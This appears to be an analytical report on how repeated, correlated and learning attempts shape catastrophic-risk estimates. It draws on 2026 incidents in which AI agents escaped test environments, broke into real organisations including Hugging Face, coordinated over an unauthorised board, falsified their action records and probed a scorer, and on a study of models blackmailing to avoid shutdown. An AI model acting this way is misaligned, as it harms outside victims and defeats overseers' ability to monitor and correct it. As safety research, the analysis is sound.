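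They then simulated a market to see when this causes harm. As AI models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, prices followed the asset's real value more closely. In another version, every AI trader read the same eight comments each round, all claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders were AIs, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. Between 42% and 68% of orders pushed the price in the right direction, depending on the model, compared with all of them when the comments were neutral.

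This kind of harm requires many traders to fail at once, since a few mistaken traders would hardly move the price. But the simulation made those failures easy to produce, because the comments told the traders to use the lower value and each market contained copies of only one model. The researchers also ran each condition only three times.

The strongest measured correlation between copies comes from *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers. They ran 18,000 tasks in which one AI agent handed work over to another, and a fixed program checked whether each agent had kept to its rules. When both agents were copies of the same Mistral model, both failed in 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. If two agents each failed independently in 30% of tasks, that figure would be only 18%.

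Replacing one agent with a different model significantly reduced the correlation. Once the models were different, it made no significant difference whether they also came from different companies, although the researchers had predicted that changing the company would help. They had specified these comparisons in advance, which makes the results more credible. However, a handover isn't quite the same as two separate attempts, because poor work by the first agent may cause the second to fail.

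Bhardwaj and colleagues also show that we can say little about a chain's chance of success without knowing how its steps are related. If four steps each work 75% of the time, all four work 32% of the time if they are independent, but the figure could be anywhere from zero to 75% if we assume nothing about how they are related. They propose narrowing this range by measuring how often particular combinations of steps succeed together. In one test with four stages, measuring 14 of these frequencies instead of ten raised the guaranteed minimum from 25% to 41%. Almost nobody has such measurements for a chain of steps that must all succeed to cause a catastrophe, so forecasters have to use their own judgment to estimate how likely each step is, given that the earlier ones succeeded.

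Agents that start out different can also become more alike by working together. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of agents that wrote code, screened job applicants or reviewed scientific papers over several rounds of discussion. In all three tasks, the agents' scores converged, moved towards the extremes and became harder to shift. Discussion reduced the total number of security flaws in the code but made certain flaws more common. When the researchers instructed one agent in the hiring task to be biased, the bias spread to the other agents and persisted after the researchers removed that agent.

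Mixing different models in one group did not solve the problem. This is compatible with the finding that changing the model reduces shared failures, because the two studies measured different things. Bhardwaj and colleagues counted how often two agents failed on the same task, while Ganesh and colleagues followed groups of agents that kept responding to one another. A different model may start with different blind spots and still adopt the group's opinion after a few rounds.

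All of these studies deal with mistakes or biased judgements, but a takeover would require models to choose to do harm. Anthropic tested such choices in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies and let them send emails. In one scenario, the model discovered that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

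Models from five developers mostly made the same harmful choice in the same situation. If real systems behaved like this, a common trigger could lead many of them to do harm at once. But Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid being shut down, and some of the other models blackmailed much less often. We can't tell from the results whether the models behaved alike because of their training or because the situation pushed them all so hard in one direction. Anthropic said it had not seen this behaviour in real use.

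The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists correlated failure among agents built on the same model as a known concern, but describes the evidence from deployed systems as limited. The studies support the claim that capable models share many errors. They provide much weaker evidence that different models share harmful goals, and very little evidence about how often shared errors or goals would lead to many failures at once outside a laboratory.

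### One testing fault at four AI companies

A 2026 case shows how a single supplier can expose models from several developers to the same risk. Irregular is a company with about 45 employees that tests AI models before their release, according to The Indian Express. During its hacking tests, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all broke into the systems of real organisations. The test computers were connected to the internet when they were not supposed to be.

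Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes one of the tests. A model had to help a malicious employee of a fictional company steal data from the company's database. Irregular's engineers made up the company's name and later discovered that it matched a real web domain. The instructions gave the fictional target's location on Irregular's own network, and in the vast majority of runs the model stayed there. In a handful, models attacked the real site instead, usually late in the run, after hundreds of steps. Irregular says these attacks were hard to spot because the records of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity.

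The developers disclosed the break-ins separately:

| Developer | What its models did | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Broke into three organisations | 30 July |
| OpenAI | Broke into a website with the same name as the fictional target | 4 August |
| Meta | Exploited a security flaw at one company | 5 August |
| Google | Got into the systems of three companies | 18 September |

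The table's counts add up to eight break-ins at organisations, but there may be fewer than eight victims. Irregular says models from several of its customers targeted the same real domain, so more than one developer may have reported the same site.

The discoveries began on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed a different incident, in which its models had attacked Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic started reviewing its own past tests. It found all three of its incidents by 24 July and told Irregular about them on 27 July. The two victims it had managed to contact had not noticed anything. OpenAI (2026) says Irregular notified it on 29 July, and Google heard from Irregular at the end of the month.

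Google did not make Gemini's break-ins public until The Wall Street Journal reported them in September. Google says it made sure the three companies knew, and according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*, it also notified the authorities. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google saw no need to announce the incidents publicly because the model had done no damage. Gemini had guessed a password in one case and found login details left in public online repositories in the other two. Google says the model stopped each time it identified the company as real, and Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google therefore did not regard the incidents as misalignment.

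Irregular had published its own account in August, saying it had waited until all the relevant customers had commented publicly. Only three developers had done so by then, and Google's confirmation came weeks later. Readers of the account could reasonably have concluded that three developers were affected, when there were at least four.

Irregular does not regard the disclosures as separate incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, rejects this in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He points out that incidents with the same root cause can still be separate. Anthropic's account supports his view, because the coincidence of names explains only some of its break-ins. For example, Claude's malicious software package came from a scenario in which a fictional company's instructions mentioned a package that did not exist.

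All the cases seem to share one cause, the internet connection. If the four developers had each used a different testing company, and each company had an independent 5% chance of making this mistake, the chance that at least one developer's models reached the internet would have been 19%. The chance that all four developers' models did would have been about one in 160,000. With a single testing company, both chances are 5%, so sharing a company made it less likely that any developer would be affected but far more likely that all four would be.

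Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the case is therefore mainly about how developers manage a supplier, and that it differs from four laboratories independently losing control of their models. This is a good reason not to count the four disclosures as independent evidence that AI systems escape. But it doesn't explain what the models did once they were online, which varied between runs. Most never left the simulation, and some of those that did stopped partway through.

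The attack on Hugging Face was a separate event with a different cause. OpenAI says it happened during one of its own internal tests, in an environment with very restricted network access, although The Irish Times links it to Irregular. The models found and combined several security flaws to get out, then broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test. In Irregular's tests, the way out was already open. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* warns against conflating the two failures. Estimates of how often AI systems can defeat real containment should count the Hugging Face attack and leave out Irregular's cases.

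The main argument against finding Irregular's cases alarming is that the models were following instructions. Their task was to hack, and Anthropic and OpenAI both say the models had been told they had no internet access. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, also says the models did what the tests required.

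This false information was a shared cause because it gave every model the same reason to treat a real company as part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks its models might have behaved differently if the instructions had said that they could reach the internet. At one point, Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its malicious package would be unacceptable if the internet were real. It then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers showed a date in 2026.

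The objection is convincing about the models' goals, since nothing in these cases suggests that models from four companies secretly shared one. It is less convincing as a defence of their judgement, because Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, was still investigating Anthropic's incidents in early October. If any of the models had been looking for a chance to escape, one contractor's mistake would have given all of them that chance within the same few months.

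## Attackers and AI copies that learn from failed attempts

Attempts can also affect one another because whoever makes the next attempt may have learned from the last failure. The basic formula leaves this out, since it gives the hundredth attempt the same chance of success as the first.

Suppose the first attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and experience raises the chance in proportion to the square root of the number of attempts. If all the earlier attempts have failed, attempt number k then succeeds with probability

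p_k = 0.1% × √k

The fourth attempt has a 0.2% chance of success, the 25th has 0.5% and the 100th has 1%. Multiplying all 100 chances of failure together gives a 51% chance that every attempt fails. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 49%, compared with 9.5% if nobody learned anything.

It matters a great deal who learns from whom.

| Who makes the 100 attempts | Chance of at least one success |
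|---|---|
| 100 attackers who make one attempt each and share nothing | 9.5% |
| Ten attackers who make ten attempts each and learn only from their own | 20% |
| One attacker who makes all 100 | 49% |
| 100 attackers who make one attempt each and learn from everyone before them | 49% |

The square root is an arbitrary choice, and real learning may stop early. If p reached 0.3% at the ninth attempt and stayed there, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 25%.

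Attackers and AI copies can learn from a failed attempt only if the person or AI that failed survives or leaves a record, someone finds out why the attempt failed, and that knowledge reaches whoever tries next.

### Aum Shinrikyo's repeated failures

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo shows how hard the second requirement can be to meet. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) examines the sect's weapons programmes with the help of former insiders. Bleek contributed to the early stages of that research and draws on it in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

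In 1990 the sect drove trucks around Tokyo and two American naval bases, spraying what it hoped was a deadly toxin. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, and the authorities did not notice. In 1992 it turned to anthrax, which also caused no known human casualties. It went back to the toxin in 1993 and failed again. Meanwhile, it had been working on chemical weapons, which eventually replaced the biological ones. Its sarin killed and injured people on several occasions.

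Bleek describes how the sect persisted and tried to correct its mistakes. He thinks repeated failure did not discourage it, and that the lack of consequences emboldened it. But the sect became more dangerous by changing its method, and there is little sign that its biological attacks came closer to working between 1990 and 1993.

One reason may be that failures teach little when an attack works only if every step succeeds. Bleek thinks the sect most likely never obtained a dangerous strain of either organism, but that several later steps would probably have failed too. When several steps fail, fixing one makes no visible difference, because the attack still harms nobody. The sect would have had to test each step separately to know whether it was making progress.

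A written record of a failed attempt is less useful to the next attacker if success depends on practical skill. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports Danzig's view that working with bacteria takes hands-on experience, whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe.

The sect could keep trying partly because its weapons didn't work. Several members accidentally exposed themselves to the material and reported no ill effects. Bleek thinks they would almost certainly have exposed themselves in the same way if the material had been potent. A group that gets closer to a working biological weapon therefore runs a greater risk of killing the members who have experience from earlier attempts.

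Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, emphasises how hard biological attacks are, since even a rich, highly motivated group with dedicated staff failed. Bleek agrees that they are harder than people often claim, but warns that successful attacks may follow failed ones. A forecaster who starts with the earlier beta distribution, which has a mean of 1%, and sees 100 failures should lower the estimate of p to about 0.09% if nobody is learning. If the attackers are learning, p may be rising even as the failures accumulate, so the forecaster needs to know whether the failures are getting closer to success, which a count of them doesn't show.

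Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, so its knowledge did not depend on one person. A lone attacker who dies or goes to prison after one attempt usually cannot try again, and has no colleagues to carry on. Some leave documents, such as the manifesto of the Norwegian terrorist Anders Behring Breivik, which Bleek mentions. It advocated biological weapons, though there is no evidence that Breivik obtained any. A manifesto like this may increase the number of attempts by persuading other people to try, but it contains no failed experiments for them to learn from. Lone attackers are therefore closest to the first row of the table, unless a trial or a news report reveals their mistakes.

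### More attacks or better attacks

Aum is only one group, and an unusual one, but researchers have also looked for signs of learning in the timing of thousands of attacks. Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011) studied insurgents in Afghanistan and Iraq and terrorist groups around the world. They reported in *Science* that the time between a group's fatal attacks is a good predictor of how fast later ones will follow.

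An earlier version of the paper, *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, explains the method for the two wars. For each province, the researchers listed the days on which insurgents killed at least one soldier of the American-led coalition. They then fitted the gaps between these days to a progress curve, a formula that people also use to describe how factories and surgical teams speed up with practice:

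τₙ = τ₁ × n^(−b)

Here τ₁ is the first gap, τₙ is the nth, and b determines how quickly the gaps shrink. If the first gap is 100 days and b is 0.5, the fourth gap is 50 days and the 25th is 20 days. The provinces' values of b were scattered around 0.5. Gaps tended to shrink faster in provinces where the first gap was long, though this may be partly because the researchers estimated both numbers from the same fitted line.

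Johnson and colleagues explain the curve as an arms race. The insurgents adapt quickly and sometimes get ahead of a stronger but slower army, which then tries to catch up. If the lead changes at random, like a running score of coin tosses, its typical size grows with the square root of the number of steps. If a bigger lead also means more frequent fatal attacks, b is 0.5. The trend can also reverse, as it did late in the Iraq war, when the gaps grew longer.

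Fatal days come closer together if insurgents attack more often or if each attack is more likely to kill, so shorter gaps do not prove that p was rising. The researchers left out attacks that killed no soldiers, because these happened almost every day, so their data cannot show what share of attacks succeeded.

*The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (Clauset and Gleditsch, 2009) separates the frequency of attacks from their severity. It analyses 910 organisations that were active at some point between 1968 and 2008.

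| Stage of a group's history | Median time until the next attack |
|---|---|
| After the first attack | 124 days |
| After the 12th | 35 days |
| After the 25th | 21 days |

A group would make about three attacks a year at the first of these rates and about 17 at the last. A typical group probably speeds up less than these figures suggest, because only groups that survived long enough could reach a 25th attack, and some of them may have been fast from the start. Only 23% of the groups made more than ten attacks.

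The study found no significant link between a group's experience and how deadly its attacks were. A group's first deadly attack killed 6.7 people on average, while deadly attacks by groups with more than 100 earlier attacks killed 5.1.

Clauset and Gleditsch think groups attack more frequently over time mainly because they grow. In their model, each cell of a group takes about the same time to plan every attack. Attacks bring publicity and recruits, the recruits form new cells, and all the cells work in parallel. The gap between attacks should then shrink in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of attacks so far, and the data fit this closely. They infer that learning to work more efficiently plays a smaller part, and they criticise the arms-race explanation because it is hard to test.

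Their evidence for their own explanation is also incomplete. They found that larger groups attack more often, but they had only a rough estimate of each group's maximum size and could not observe groups growing after each attack. A group that learned to plan faster might produce a similar curve.

Still, the evidence suggests that experience increases a terrorist group's number of attempts more than the damage from each one. For catastrophic risk, that is much less worrying than a rise in p, the chance that each attempt succeeds. An attack that will almost certainly fail is still unlikely to succeed even once if a group tries it 17 times a year instead of three.

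Clauset and Gleditsch add that terrorism cannot be mass-produced, because people have to plan each attack around its target. They thought that without advances in general artificial intelligence, this would probably be true even of cyberattacks.

### How AI copies could learn from one another

A copy's weights do not change during a run. Whatever it learns is lost when the run ends unless something outside the copy preserves it, so an isolated copy is much like a lone attacker who fails once. Knowledge can reach later copies in three ways.

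- Copies can share their findings during a task, so that one begins where another left off.
- A developer can train a later model on records of what earlier models did, such as transcripts or reports of incidents. The new model could learn which approaches failed and why. This takes much longer than a message between copies, and the developer could remove such records from the training data.
- A developer can reward success. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many tasks, and the developer's software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common. If cheating earns a high score and nobody notices, later copies will cheat more often. None of them has to remember the earlier runs or understand why cheating worked.

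Suppose a model cheats in one run in 1,000, and each round of training raises the odds of cheating by 5%. After 100 rounds it would cheat in about 12% of runs. Training here increases the number of attempts at cheating, and it would also raise p if more effective ways of cheating scored higher than clumsy ones. But training can only reinforce behaviour that occurs during training and scores well, so it more obviously leads to cheating on tests than to taking over the world.

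There is little direct evidence on how far the two training routes could spread knowledge of harmful actions, but detailed evidence now shows that copies can share findings during a task.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how knowledge spread among the agents. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

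The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each had to attack a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. This is impossible for perhaps 30% to 40% of the programs, because the specified flaw does not give an attacker enough control.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. But they all downloaded software from the same internal store, where they could see traces of one another's activity. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a message in the store asking for ideas. Other agents found it and replied. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

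Useful discoveries spread quickly among the agents. Within an hour of the first message, one agent suggested that they could calculate the hidden data without attacking the target program, and another later confirmed that this worked.

Agents also passed knowledge on to later runs. About ten hours after the message board began, a second agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger remaining budget. The founder sent it a file of notes. The second agent saw that the founder had already checked one possibility, so it did not repeat the check. It later assigned work to others, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received tasks that originated with it.

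The agents also learned from failures. One agent volunteered for an experiment that might crash its own run, announced what it was about to do, and then went silent. Over the next ten minutes, the others concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the experiment, so hundreds of agents could learn from the mistake even though the first agent could not.

Several of the agents' joint projects relied on volunteers like this. Some agents wanted to know how the test's automatic scorer worked. An agent normally couldn't find out, because it stopped running after submitting its answer, so they set up scripts that would send information to the board after that point. A script could interfere with scoring and make the agent that set it up fail, while any benefit went to others. Some agents looked for others that had little budget left and pressed them to take part. One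 volunteer's script eventually revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. The agent that had first suggested these scripts set one up too, but deleted it minutes before submitting because it judged the risk too high.

A discovery had to be easy to reuse before it spread. At least three agents found ways to falsify the record of their own actions before another agent introduced the method that others adopted. One of the three stopped running about 22 seconds after it succeeded, probably because it had crashed its own system. The other two do not seem to have posted instructions that others could easily follow. The agent whose method spread shared working code, which others copied within hours and improved over the next two days. By the end of 13 July, at least 96 agents had falsified some part of their records, though only in small tests.

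The attack on Hugging Face began as part of this work, with the agents hoping to find information there about the scorer. On 10 July one agent found working login credentials, and early the next morning it found a way to read private files. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it. The share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90% within hours.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but few held back. The investigators found one that refused entirely, calling the attack malicious activity. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. A few considered alerting a human, but none of them tried.

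### What the agents wanted

Wijk and colleagues think the agents' main motive was to find out how to deceive the scorer. They used an AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and each agent could have several motives. It found that 97 were trying to get information about the scorer or access to it, 89 were trying to get solutions or records of other agents' work, and 21 were trying to help other agents. Seizing power for its own sake was not among the motives listed, but 66 agents had a broader interest in obtaining credentials or shared computing resources. This is a limited example of Carlsmith's point that power is useful for almost any objective.

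The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators cannot rule out that the model misled them. The rest were copies of a research model that OpenAI had not intended for release. The classification of motives is especially uncertain because the investigators did not have time to check it in detail.

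OpenAI also limited the dates the investigators could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they flag in the text. They did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training or assess OpenAI's planned fixes. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May, and one of its researchers told the investigators that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. Either might help explain why the agents cooperated so readily, but the investigators did not test this.

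### Did sharing make the agents more successful?

Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. They could not measure an increase in p because they had no comparison group of isolated agents with the same tasks and budgets. Their judgement is plausible because some of the milestones depended on information from agents that had already stopped running.

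Sharing also spread a serious mistake. After reading the paper about the test, the agents came to believe that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer apparently did neither, so any agent could have received full marks by submitting the hidden data it had calculated. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to defeat this nonexistent check. If they had worked alone, some might have submitted the data and succeeded.

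The agents also failed at several of their larger aims. They repeatedly announced explanations for why their systems sometimes restarted, which other agents then disproved. They apparently never found a way to erase the earlier parts of their transcripts, and the attack on Hugging Face produced little that helped them deceive the scorer. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment, probably because of an outside process. We therefore can't know what they would have achieved with more time.

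Erasing the shared record did not stop the agents for long. They had used an earlier message board in the same software store in June. On 6 July OpenAI switched to a fresh version of the store, which it says wiped the messages, but by 8 July new agents had found ways to communicate again. The new agents were likely to find the same methods as the old ones without learning from them, because they had similar tasks and the same kind of access, and many probably had the same weights.

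### How to count copies that pool their results

Copies that share their findings are neither independent trials nor simple duplicates. In the example where the first attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, 100 attempts could give very different results.

| How the 100 copies are related | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| They all succeed or all fail together | 0.1% |
| They are independent | 9.5% |
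| They work in groups of ten, and each group learns from all the earlier groups | 47% |
| Each copy learns from all the earlier copies | 49% |

If all 100 copies acted at the same moment, none could learn from another's failure. In this example, copies that act in successive groups of ten do almost as well as copies that act one at a time. Human attackers might need months to pass on what they had learned from ten failures, while the agents on the message board sometimes did it in minutes.

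Pooling also makes a large number of successes more likely. Once one copy finds a working method and shares it, the others can use it until someone blocks it, instead of each having to find their own.

It is more accurate to count the overall break-in at Hugging Face as one attempt by a large workforce than as 700 independent attempts, because most of the 700 agents used methods that others had found. Their experiments and failures raised the attempt's chance of success. For a smaller step, such as finding a way to read private files, a forecaster could count each try separately and let p rise from one to the next.

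## Defenders that learn from failed attempts, and AI systems that wait

Defenders can learn from failed attempts too. If a failed attempt exposes a flaw and they fix it, p, the chance of success, falls for later attempts that would have relied on it.

Suppose p starts at 1% and falls by a tenth after every failure. If all the earlier attempts have failed, attempt number k succeeds with probability

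p_k = 1% × 0.9^(k−1)

The tenth attempt has a 0.39% chance of success and the 50th has less than 0.01%. Even over endless attempts, these chances add up to only 10%. The probability of at least one success is 9.5%, which is one minus the product of all the chances of failure. If p had stayed at 1%, the probability of at least one success in 500 attempts would have been over 99%.

But defenders can't learn from a failure that nobody notices. If they notice only one in five, p falls by an average of 2% per failure instead of 10%, and the probability of at least one success rises to about 39%. This calculation applies the 2% decline after every failure, but giving each failure a one-in-five chance of causing the full 10% decline produces almost the same answer.

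In general, let d be the share of failures that defenders notice, and r the fraction by which each noticed failure cuts p. If p starts at a small value p₁, the probability that an endless series of attempts ever succeeds is roughly

1 − e^(−p₁/(d × r))

The number of attempts has dropped out of the formula. With p₁ at 1%, the exact results are as follows.

| Share of failures noticed | Cut in p after each noticed failure | Chance of success in 100 attempts | Chance in endless attempts |
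|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| All | 10% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| One in five | 10% | 35% | 39% |
| One in 50 | 10% | 60% | 99% |
| None | none | 63% | 100% |

Detection and repair therefore determine the overall chance of success, provided that repairs keep working. If p stopped falling once it reached 0.1%, because some weakness was too expensive to fix, 1,000 attempts would give a 66% chance of at least one success. Attackers may also learn from failures. If each failure taught them enough to raise p by 5%, the chance of success over endless attempts would be 17% instead of 9.5%. If each raised p by 15%, the attackers would outpace the repairs, and enough attempts would make success almost certain.

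### How long the incidents of 2026 went unnoticed

The AI incidents of 2026 were not attempts at catastrophe, but they give some idea of how quickly AI companies notice failures.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | January | August |
| Three other break-ins by Claude models | From April | Late July |
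| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July |
| An OpenAI research model reached the internet | 20 September | About the same day |

Anthropic looked for its incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure, and the office of US Rep. Casar wrote in a letter that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught them. OpenAI was also slow to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

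Because the table can include only incidents that someone has found, it may make companies look as if they are getting faster at finding them when they are not. If an incident in October took as long to find as the one in January, nobody would know about it until the following May.

More cases have come out since the summer. OpenAI published six reports in September under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*) and four more in October. It rated two of the October incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI had admitted to at least 80 cases of agents exceeding their limits and had overlooked earlier warnings about escapes (Centrum.cz,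 *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*). OpenAI disputes the allegations and objects that the suit singles it out for risks the whole field faces.

Nobody can calculate d, the share of failures noticed, from these cases, because they leave out the unnoticed ones. Anthropic has come closest to checking. After its first search missed the January incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring about Anthropic's past, but Claude also did much of the first search, and similar models may miss the same things.

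People can also see a warning where there isn't one. After November outages at Microsoft, an American aviation agency and a large bank, the US Homeland Security Secretary passed on a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the causes were a network capacity shortage, a router installation and a software bug.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused and changed

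*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. The pause lasted two weeks. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) compares it with Anthropic's pause, which lasted several weeks but covered only the riskier parts of the company's reinforcement learning.

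Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company had been relying on one layer of protection, the set-up of the test environment, and added several more. It paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside partners until the partners had agreed to new rules. The rules require partners to verify before every test that the environment is sealed and that the task can be solved, and to tell the model not to use the internet instead of telling it that there is no internet. By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed the tests and most of the training.

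Even after OpenAI's first round of repairs, one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet on 20 September. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, started again on 1 October. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They escaped through previously unknown software flaws and more configuration errors, which OpenAI says it then fixed.

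One of the flaws they found was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying fault in their source code in February without realising it was a security problem, and had not released a new version. Users therefore remained exposed for months afterwards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal safeguards during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI says it has patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified this.

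A company can also respond to a failure by allowing fewer attempts. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Withholding it from the public prevents a very large number of runs, though OpenAI can still run it internally.

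Some evidence suggests that p has fallen for one kind of misbehaviour. Anthropic built a simulation of the exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had published malicious software. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a much bigger cut than the tenth in the example. However, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so their behaviour on the real internet could be better or worse. Anthropic had also been revising its training since at least the spring, so the July incidents may have contributed little to the improvement. A 30% chance per run still gives a 97% chance of at least one harmful action in ten runs.

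Repairs can introduce new faults. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI thinks training meant to make models resist malicious instructions hidden in their inputs may have caused this, but is uncertain, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

Pauses are also expensive. In its October filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training a new model for more than a month, in this case to protect its weights from theft. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. A company that expects to lose its lead has a reason to choose the quickest repair over the most thorough one.

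### Configuration errors or something deeper

How much a company learns from a failure depends on what it thinks went wrong. On one view, most of the 2026 incidents were configuration errors, and the remedy is to seal the test environment properly. Anthropic still believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI also attributed its September incident to a configuration error, and described its agents' actions in July as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the tests.

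In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to operational failures, largely because its models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It no longer accepts this as a full explanation, and says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the original run and gave it clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it generally continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model had stopped its attack in the original incident, but it continued in most of the reruns.

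Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. Anthropic concluded that biased reasoning about the evidence and a willingness to cause harm to finish a task recurred to varying degrees across the incidents. It found no sign of goals beyond the task or of coordination between agents.

The two views are compatible, because each break-in required both an open connection and a model that would use it, so fixing either would have prevented the break-in. But making a model less reckless helps wherever a mistake occurs, while sealing one environment protects only that environment. The configuration view also fits the attack on Hugging Face poorly, since those agents had to break out of their environment.

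METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. The Decoder thinks an investigation should establish which models were involved, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. It should also establish why the incident happened, including whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour and whether the planned remedy would address the cause. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, search the training data and interview staff, which METR thinks could take weeks or months. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI, while Anthropic has agreed to an initial eight weeks for its own incidents.

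In the falling-p example, suppose ten separate faults each account for a tenth of p. Repairing one fault after each failure cuts p by a tenth at first. Suppose instead that an investigation finds why the model exploits whatever fault it meets, and the developer can halve that tendency after each failure. The total probability over endless attempts then falls from 9.5% to 2%.

The record before July suggests that noticing failures was not enough. In a May report, METR documented 44 incidents, including escapes from test environments and attempts to hide what an agent had done. At Anthropic, automated checks flagged some faulty training tasks, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms and left the tasks in use.

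A company may struggle to find a root cause even when it looks for one. Anthropic could not identify a single source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning. It has better evidence about what causes recklessness. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating, and in simulations that model broke out of its environment and attacked other systems to score well. None of the released Anthropic models they tested behaved as badly in the same simulations. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, though Anthropic does not claim that it was the only cause of the real incidents.

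### Whether the next warning will come in time

A warning shot is a failed or limited attempt that people notice in time to prevent the next one. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three people who investigated the attack on Hugging Face, thinks the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. This is her own view, not METR's.

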